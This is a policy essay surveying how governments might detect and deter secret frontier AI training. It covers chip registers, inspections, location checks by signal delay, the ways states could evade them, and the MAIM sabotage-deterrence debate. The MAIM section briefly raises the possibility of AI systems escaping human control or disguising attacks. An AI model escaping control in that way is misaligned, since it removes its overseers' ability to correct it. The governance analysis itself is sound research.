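In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real project, and the system would catch 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right, because harmless cases are so much more common than real projects.

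A government should still take the alarm seriously, since it raises the probability of a secret project from 5% to 30%. But if the government attacked after every alarm, seven in ten attacks would hit a rival with no secret project. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 1%, so monitoring can also reassure a government.

Whether a government acts on a 30% chance that a suspected project is real depends on what it thinks is at stake. An attack looks worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a real project is more than about 2.4 times the harm of attacking by mistake. A government that expects a hidden superintelligence to end its independence could easily believe the benefit is that large, so it might attack even while thinking the alarm was probably false.

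Checking a second source usually makes more sense if there is time. If a separate source with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to 77%. But the two sources have to be independent. A stockpile of chips and a new power station might both belong to the same harmless cloud service, and then the second sign adds little. Checking also uses up breakout time, so governments that expect very fast AI progress will feel more pressure to act on the first alarm.

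A government's prior beliefs matter just as much. In May 2025, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Mr Kuiken, a member of a US commission on China, as saying that Americans should always assume China's best AI is "behind the curtain". If that assumption raised the initial probability of a secret project from 5% to 30%, a single alarm would raise it to 77%. Assuming the worst guards against another surprise like R1, but it also leads governments to treat weak evidence as strong.

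False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state can be punished even if it has no secret project. Suppose half of all alarms lead to a response in which the suspected state loses 200 points. If a secret project triggers an alarm 80% of the time, a state that runs one expects to lose 80 points. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a state without one expects to lose 10, so restraint reduces its expected loss by 70. If the false alarm rate rose to 40%, restraint would reduce it by only 40.

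Using several detection methods makes a secret project harder to hide, because the state has to defeat all of them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes this point about technical checks on chips, where a cheat who fails to stay hidden even once is caught. Five independent methods that each detect 30% of projects would together detect 83%. But if each had a 3% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in 14% of harmless cases. A government that acts on any single alarm would therefore detect more projects but also make more mistakes. If it dismisses every anomaly as a malfunction, a cheat can use that excuse to avoid being caught.

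### Smaller training runs and the case for tracking chips

Detection becomes harder as developers need less compute to get the same result. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, better algorithms roughly triple the efficiency of training and better chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued for two years, a result that now takes 130 MW would take less than 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which satellite detection seems reliable.

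This is most worrying if a particular level of capability is dangerous in itself. If the danger comes from being ahead, a project with far less compute than its rivals would probably still trail them, because they will have advanced too.

Distributed training, which spreads a run over several sites, makes searching for buildings a less useful way to detect a secret project. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a determined state could afford it. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Google DeepMind method cut the communication needed between sites about a hundredfold with similar results. The tests used models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so they do not show that the method works as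 well for the largest models.

Spreading a secret project across many sites also gives rivals more chances to discover it. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, a rival would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Finding one small site might not reveal the whole project, but it would help investigators decide where to look next.

These difficulties strengthen Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use in 2024, so a search for data centres would mostly find ones not used for AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, and a tracked chip remains on record whether it goes to a large campus or a small warehouse.

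Tracking works less well for chips that have already left the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The plan's designers think the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 300,000, enough for a substantial secret project. The 98.5% estimate also depends on both governments cooperating.

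Without cooperation, the American and Chinese governments can each count only some of the other's AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute and that the Commerce Department track American chip sales (recommendations 12 and 18). Washington could learn a good deal from sales records about legal exports to China, but little about smuggled chips or those that China makes itself. Beijing has no comparable power over the companies that supply American data centres. To get a complete count, each government would need the other to open its records and let someone check them.

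## Verification agreements and how they would deter cheating

If two governments want a fuller count than satellites and spies can provide, they could agree to let each other check. A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections and technical checks that states use to confirm that others are keeping an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through an example in which the US and China must each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. The two countries could keep developing AI but could not surprise each other with a large new model.

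Inspections make a secret training run more likely to be discovered and the evidence easier to act on. A satellite photograph of an unexplained building proves little, and a government that learned about a project from a spy may not want to reveal how it knows. But if a joint inspection team finds an undeclared cluster of chips, a known party has broken a written rule and both sides have witnesses. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so keeping inspectors out wouldn't help a cheat much.

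The regime also removes the best excuse for cheating, that the other side is probably cheating too. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate this fear with numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every mental task, and a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back. They consider that outcome as bad as losing control, so they will build it. But if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back becomes the safer choice.

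The earlier inequality shows why detection alone may not be enough to deter cheating. The frightened state valued success at 160 rather than 100 because it expected its rival to exploit its restraint. With a 20% chance that defences stop a secret run, its expected gain from one is 128, against an expected penalty of 50. If an agreement raises the chance of detection and attribution from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a response from 50% to 70%, the expected penalty rises to 126, which is still slightly less than the gain. If inspections also remove the state's fear of being exploited, the expected gain falls to 80, well below the penalty.

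The more a state could gain by racing alone, the stronger the checks must be. Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma" in which each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so fairly weak checks would be enough. If racing alone were worth 12 points, however, a state would want to cheat even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If timely detection would put both sides back in the race, at 1 point each, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 18% to make holding back the better choice.

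Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worth little, because the winner would have risked a war, loss of control of its own system, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. Daley is less confident, because a state in the lead has little reason to warn its rivals if it expects a small advantage to become a lasting monopoly. He thinks an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects that. Since neither government can be sure what the other's leaders believe, the verification regime has to deter cheating even by a government that expects a lasting monopoly.

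### Declaring data centres and counting chips

The agreement needs a ceiling on training compute, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four set a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At full speed, 1,000 of these chips would reach the lowest ceiling in 12 days, while 100,000 would need almost four months to reach the highest. A high ceiling is easier to police because inspectors don't have to watch as many modest sites, but it permits more capable models every year as training methods improve.

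Each government would then declare its data centres and the chips inside them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting the sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology. The parties might want to exempt small sites, but a government could then cheat by splitting a forbidden training run across several of them, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

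The declarations would go into a register that follows each chip from the factory onwards. New chips are easier to track because few companies make the essential components. Only three, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that chips stay at their registered locations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate physical inspections as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Replicas might fool inspectors. In a recent American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, complete with serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as a law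 firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

Inspectors could also pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office, which is too little time to bring them back from another country. One study found that a data centre replaced 0.45% of about 1,000 Nvidia chips each year because of faults, so a few extra removals would cause little disruption. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls.

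Remote location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

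A cheater could delay a chip's replies to obscure its location, or use unusually fast private lines to make it appear closer to a server than it is. Scher and Thiergart worry most about the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could use it to reply from somewhere else. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot reply, so this method cannot locate it.

Researchers have built a rudimentary tracking system for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a US congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

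Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

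The act would help the United States track the chips it exports, but it would not help China track chips in the United States. China would hardly trust location servers that an American company runs alone, so a treaty would need servers and keys that both governments had examined.

### Confirming what the declared chips are doing

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Shavit proposes to find out afterwards, in four steps:

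1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the copied data changed.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
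4. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains every fingerprint, and inspectors test whether training as described would really have led to that result.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would have to test parts of it. The chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work apart from AI training. He would exempt some chips from monitoring until someone solves this problem, and a state could use those chips to cheat.

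Another approach is to account for all of a data centre's computing capacity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month. Inspectors check the jobs the operator declares, and the capacity left over should be too small for a forbidden run. The margin of error has to be very small, though. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-days, the remaining 150,000 are enough for more than 10^25 operations at full speed.

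Baker and colleagues combine such methods in a July 2025 paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that intercept data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical layers could give much stronger evidence than the human ones, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

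| Check | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | In use elsewhere, possible now | Needs access; replicas or false video can fool it |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use elsewhere, possible now | Depends on people talking |
| Security features in current chips | On sale | May not withstand a leading cyber power |
| Location checks by signal delay | Prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | Misses chips that are switched off |
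| Repeating a sample of a data centre's answers | Prototypes | Not yet accurate enough |
| Network taps and power sensors made for treaties | Mostly proposals | Someone has to build them and both sides have to trust them |
| A neutral data centre that compares secret records | Proposal | Both sides have to secure it jointly |

The prototypes that repeat a sample of answers are meant to show that chips supposedly serving customers aren't also training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports none accurate enough to do this, though a later note in the paper calls some of the missing tools feasible at short notice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without either side having to trust the other's processors. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which they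 would still have to interpret.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a monitoring device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could be ready and tested in less than two years. Engineers could fit it to existing chips, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They also suggest a simpler measure, limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still send text answers to customers but couldn't exchange the much larger amounts of data normally needed to train a model together. Most of the other methods they studied need years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them.

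An Oxford-led team reached a similar estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025). They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across scattered sites, rapid progress in algorithms, and rules that cover even military secrets. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

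Five years is longer than even the slower, 36-month version of Gan's scenario for automated AI research. If progress is that fast, governments that wait for a crisis to start building the devices will have to rely on inspectors, cameras and informants.

### What random checks can find

Inspectors could not examine millions of chips every month, but Shavit's method needs only a sample, because a single chip with the fingerprint of a forbidden run exposes the whole run. Suppose a violation used 1% of the registered chips. One random check has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is

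1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This result depends heavily on the share of chips that took part, but hardly at all on the total number of chips. If 1% took part, 300 checks work as well among 10 million chips as among 100,000.

| Share of registered chips used in the violation | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |
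| None | 0% |

Some chips used in a violation might carry no fingerprint. Shavit assumes that each chip records one every ten days on average, so about 95% would have at least one after a month. If 1% of chips were used in the violation, the missing fingerprints would lower the chance of detection only slightly, to 94%.

A worldwide regime would need many more checks if its ceiling on training runs were low. Shavit considers a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together they would have about 1.5 times the computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. A month-long run of 10^25 operations would use about one chip in 7,800, and inspectors would need roughly 232,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching it. If each inspector managed 1,000 checks a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy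 Agency (IAEA) in 2021. For the same chance of catching a run 100 times larger, they would need fewer than 2,400 checks a year.

Several companies could each lend a few chips to a shared training run, so that the run used only a very small share of any one company's chips. Shavit proposes sampling chips from all companies together, as if they had a single owner. Inspectors must also choose the chips themselves, because a state that knows which chips they will check can use others for the run.

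The easiest way to evade sample inspections is to use chips missing from the register. If a violation used only unregistered chips, inspectors could check every registered chip and find nothing. If half the chips were registered, a violation that would otherwise involve 1% of the register would involve about 0.5%, and the chance of catching it with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced. At full speed, these could perform 10^27 operations in 12 days, enough to break even the highest of the four proposed ceilings. A state could hardly hide that many chips in one place, but a tenth of them could perform the same number of operations in about four months.

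Hidden chips pose the greatest danger when the agreement begins. If tracking from the factory works, the hidden stock then stops growing and gradually becomes outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the search for existing hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, especially if smaller training runs become dangerous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not cover undeclared chips.

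Under an agreement, inspectors could supplement satellites and spies by demanding short-notice visits to suspicious buildings, reading electricity companies' records and interviewing engineers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, not yet law, that would offer people who report illegal chip exports rewards like those for securities whistleblowers. Officials would have to start investigating a credible report within 60 days.

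### The cost in secrets

Inspections also give a rival information it could use in a war. Daley writes that monitors of a training cluster might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support its military, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even a regular series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. The leading state has the most to lose from these disclosures, and its consent is also the most necessary to an agreement.

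The superpowers faced this problem in 1963 while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban required inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than science.

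He fears that AI could make such disputes harder to settle. A state that worries about espionage will restrict inspectors' access. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the inspected state worry more. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily break this cycle, because software that helps inspectors detect cheating also helps them extract secrets from the data they collect.

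Cryptography may make it possible to check compliance while revealing less. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The organisations could inspect the code for a test, then run it on private data, and each learned the result without seeing the others' data. The method uses confidential computing, which is already available on advanced Nvidia chips.

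Harack considers this adequate for commercial models but not for state secrets, because nobody designed it to resist a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both governments guard. Each country's chips would record fingerprints of their work as it happened. The country would later bring the underlying data to the neutral site, where a computer would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the result. The tests could stay secret too, which would stop a developer from preparing a model to pass them.

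This would reduce how much inspections reveal, but an intelligence agency could still learn more by combining the protocol's messages with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to test how much each method detects and how much information it leaks before their governments commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later nuclear test-ban treaty, a pace that would be far too slow for AI.

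### Telling a forbidden project from an ordinary one

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that arms control can work for AI. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control: whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the economy and armed forces. Both features make AI hard to control. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model may reveal information about a country's industry and weapons together, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the country's tanks and aircraft. They therefore reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI".

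Katzke and Futerman use the same theory and agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and that no economy could depend on a system that did not exist yet. To protect military secrets, states could keep the clusters that train such models separate from those that run military AI.

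This argument is persuasive that a very large training run would be visible, but the run's size doesn't reveal whether it might produce the next commercial assistant or a system that designs its own successors. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if training could be spread across scattered sites or if better algorithms reduced the computing power it needs. A limit on the number of operations used in training avoids arguments about intent because it applies to every run above that size. However, it also restricts harmless large runs and misses dangerous small ones. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run if it gets more computing power when answering questions. He would treat the limit as an early warning and revise it regularly.

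Governments can also make forbidden projects easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the early 1960s. Armies then moved missiles into remote underground silos, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest using separate hardware or hidden digital marks to distinguish military AI. An agreement to limit training could similarly confine all large runs to a few registered sites. Any large cluster elsewhere would then be suspicious, whatever its owner said it was for.

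### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how a state can cheat on a ban that has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and ratified it. At about the same time, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that concealed a biological weapons programme. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

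In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Other countries had no right to inspect the plant. Much stronger evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

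The treaty had not convinced the Soviet officials who were breaking it that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons too, although President Nixon had ended the US offensive programme in 1969. Inspections of American laboratories might have weakened that belief, or at least made it harder for Soviet officials to use it as a justification.

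Inspectors might still have missed Biopreparat. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and companies have commercial secrets to protect. These difficulties are partly why the convention still has no permanent inspection system. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips is easier to recognise than a suspicious fermenter, which would help inspectors verify a limit on large training runs.

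Inspections limited to declared sites can also fail. In the late 1980s, the IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this failure partly to the agency's focus on individual facilities. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a country. An AI inspectorate would similarly have to look beyond its chip register.

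### After a breach

Detection deters cheating only if a response follows. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of detection and a 70% chance of a response made the expected penalty 126. If the chance of a response fell to 20%, the expected penalty would be only 36, and a state that expected to gain 80 would cheat despite the 90% chance of being caught. Governments may hesitate to respond because the evidence may be unclear, sanctions hurt both sides, and a public accusation could destroy an agreement they still value.

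Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states were to take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake in its technical enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a monitored data centre from a single point. But neither superpower would let its rival control a switch that could turn off its AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement through such devices. That prevents abuse, but if the accused state is one of those parties, it can also block the response.

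Responses are more credible when each side can carry them out alone. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on the penalties, which would escalate from more intrusive inspections to the loss of market access. For example, if a few chips were missing from the register, inspectors might visit within days, and if the government refused the visit, the other side might suspend trade in AI hardware. Because the penalties are already in the agreement, a government that imposes them is less likely to look like the aggressor.

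The timing of a penalty matters as much as its severity, because after a training run ends it is too late to remove every copy of the model. Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' target at a fraction of the actual limit on training compute and checking chips continuously, so that inspectors can catch a forbidden run while it is still going. The violator would then lose the model as well as pay the penalty.

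Opinions differ on whether an agreement needs force behind it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of returning to a race, and the war it might cause, would probably be enough to deter cheating. Their argument depends on the trust dilemma, in which no state wants to race unless others do. It is weaker for a government that expects to win before anyone can respond, which threats of sabotage are meant to deter.

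The threat to resume racing also depends on how well the honest state has preserved its ability to race. If it has kept its chips and research teams together, it can restart large training runs within weeks of discovering a breach. Otherwise, it may have to choose between sanctions, force and accepting the violator's lead.

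## The threat to sabotage a rival's project

A state that catches its rival trying to gain dominance could disable the project instead of punishing the rival afterwards, whether or not an agreement is in force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, would base deterrence on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

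### The proposal

A state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival in two ways. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers everyone if it loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a threatened rival to disable the project before completion. A state that foresees this has less reason to start.

They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, because frontier projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt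 rivals' technology as part of their job. A few sites hold much of the capability. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimate that one site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument more cautiously, saying that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the danger. The difference matters because, if MAIM is not yet in place, governments can still choose to avoid it instead of only trying to manage it.

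The proposed escalation ladder has five broad steps:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the rival has progressed.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the project without an open attack.
3. Overt cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the infrastructure that supports them.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Escalating one step at a time gives the rival repeated chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether a milder method is enough.

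To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. They also recommend that governments distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. Their main example of a destabilising project is large-scale automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

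Large data centres should be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments should also leave them vulnerable to sabotage rather than fortify or disperse them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Inspections would let governments check a suspicious project without relying only on spies, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept them. They see MAIM as a way to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

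### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Because some of its weapons would survive, it can wait until it is certain that it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the danger arrives, so it has to be right about what would happen if the project continued.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, but MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD work differently. They say they offered the comparison as a teaching aid, and that critics should not judge a preventive system by the standards of a retaliatory one.

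In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear retaliation believable and think MAIM lacks most of them. Both were at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The last column gives replies from MAIM's defenders.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Problem for MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually | Fully automated research is recognisable, and vague threats can also deter |
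| The victim sees the attack coming | Outsiders may miss or misjudge a project | Inspections would help, and any AI race has this problem |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Sabotage can stop a project without anyone tracing it |
| The ability to retaliate survives | Nobody knows whether it would | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | Slowing the project is still useful |
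| The weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape human control | This gives other states another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the system | Few officials think about AI this way | Ideas can change, as they did after nuclear weapons appeared |

A defender of MAIM who commented on the article pointed out that two of these objections concern attacks carried out by AI, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to attribute, and a country whose project was sabotaged could normally still sabotage its rival's.

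Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a project has still failed no matter who caused the failure. But an anonymous attack makes a poor warning. A developer might blame a ruined training run on a software fault, and its government would not learn that it had crossed a red line. If the saboteur claims responsibility to make the warning clear, it loses the protection from retaliation that secrecy provided. The covert step on the ladder can therefore delay a project but may not communicate much.

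### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) divides the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is to hold. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it, though the roles could be reversed, or Russia could take China's place.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. Delaney gives this premise a 70% chance.
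2. If China expects that, it attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He gives this a 60% chance.
3. If both of these things happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He gives this a 60% chance too.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply three other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
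|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The third row is the most dangerous outcome, because China has attacked and the United States is still racing. On these figures, two in five successful Chinese attacks would lead to that outcome.

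Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, the chance of that delay is 42%, the figure he reaches after the second premise, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. He mentions the best outcome, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race and China never has to attack, but his sequence leaves it out and he does not estimate it separately. His estimate therefore applies more to compellence, which means forcing a state to stop something it has begun, than to deterrence.

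He calls the premises "largely independent". Multiplying the figures doesn't require this, as long as each later one is estimated by assuming that the earlier premises hold. But such estimates are hard to make, because the same facts affect all three premises. Evidence that convinced Beijing that superintelligence would be decisive might also convince Washington that it was worth fighting for, which would make the third premise less likely.

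The second and third premises also affect each other. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If a public American promise to retaliate reduced both figures to 40%, the product would fall to 11%. If American fear of war instead raised both to 80%, the product would be 45%. The estimate is useful mainly for showing which judgements matter.

### Would China expect to lose its power?

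The case for the first premise rests on automated research, which could turn a small lead into economic and then military superiority. An American system that escaped control would be no better for China than one that obeyed the American government. Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time because American projects are not secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. However, the argument depends on the speed of progress, because China may be caught unawares if it is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow.

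The main objection, made by James Fearon, is that nuclear forces could survive even a superintelligent opponent. Delaney notes that these forces can use command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile might leave dozens ready to launch. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and value the spread of AI through the economy as much as having the best model.

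Wildeford and Delaney also noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the capability gap could widen even if the time gap stayed the same. A six-month lag is a modest disadvantage when progress is ordinary, but it would be a very large one if automated research produced several years' worth of progress in that time.

This reply answers the argument from today's small gap only if automated research speeds up that much and China believes beforehand that it will. Delaney points out that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, they might recognise the danger only after the chance to intervene had passed.

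### Would it attack the project?

A government that expects to lose its independence has a strong motive to take risks. It also has little reason to trust a promise that the United States would use its dominance kindly, since nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. Delaney therefore thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but doubts that Chinese institutions would act on it in time.

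Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

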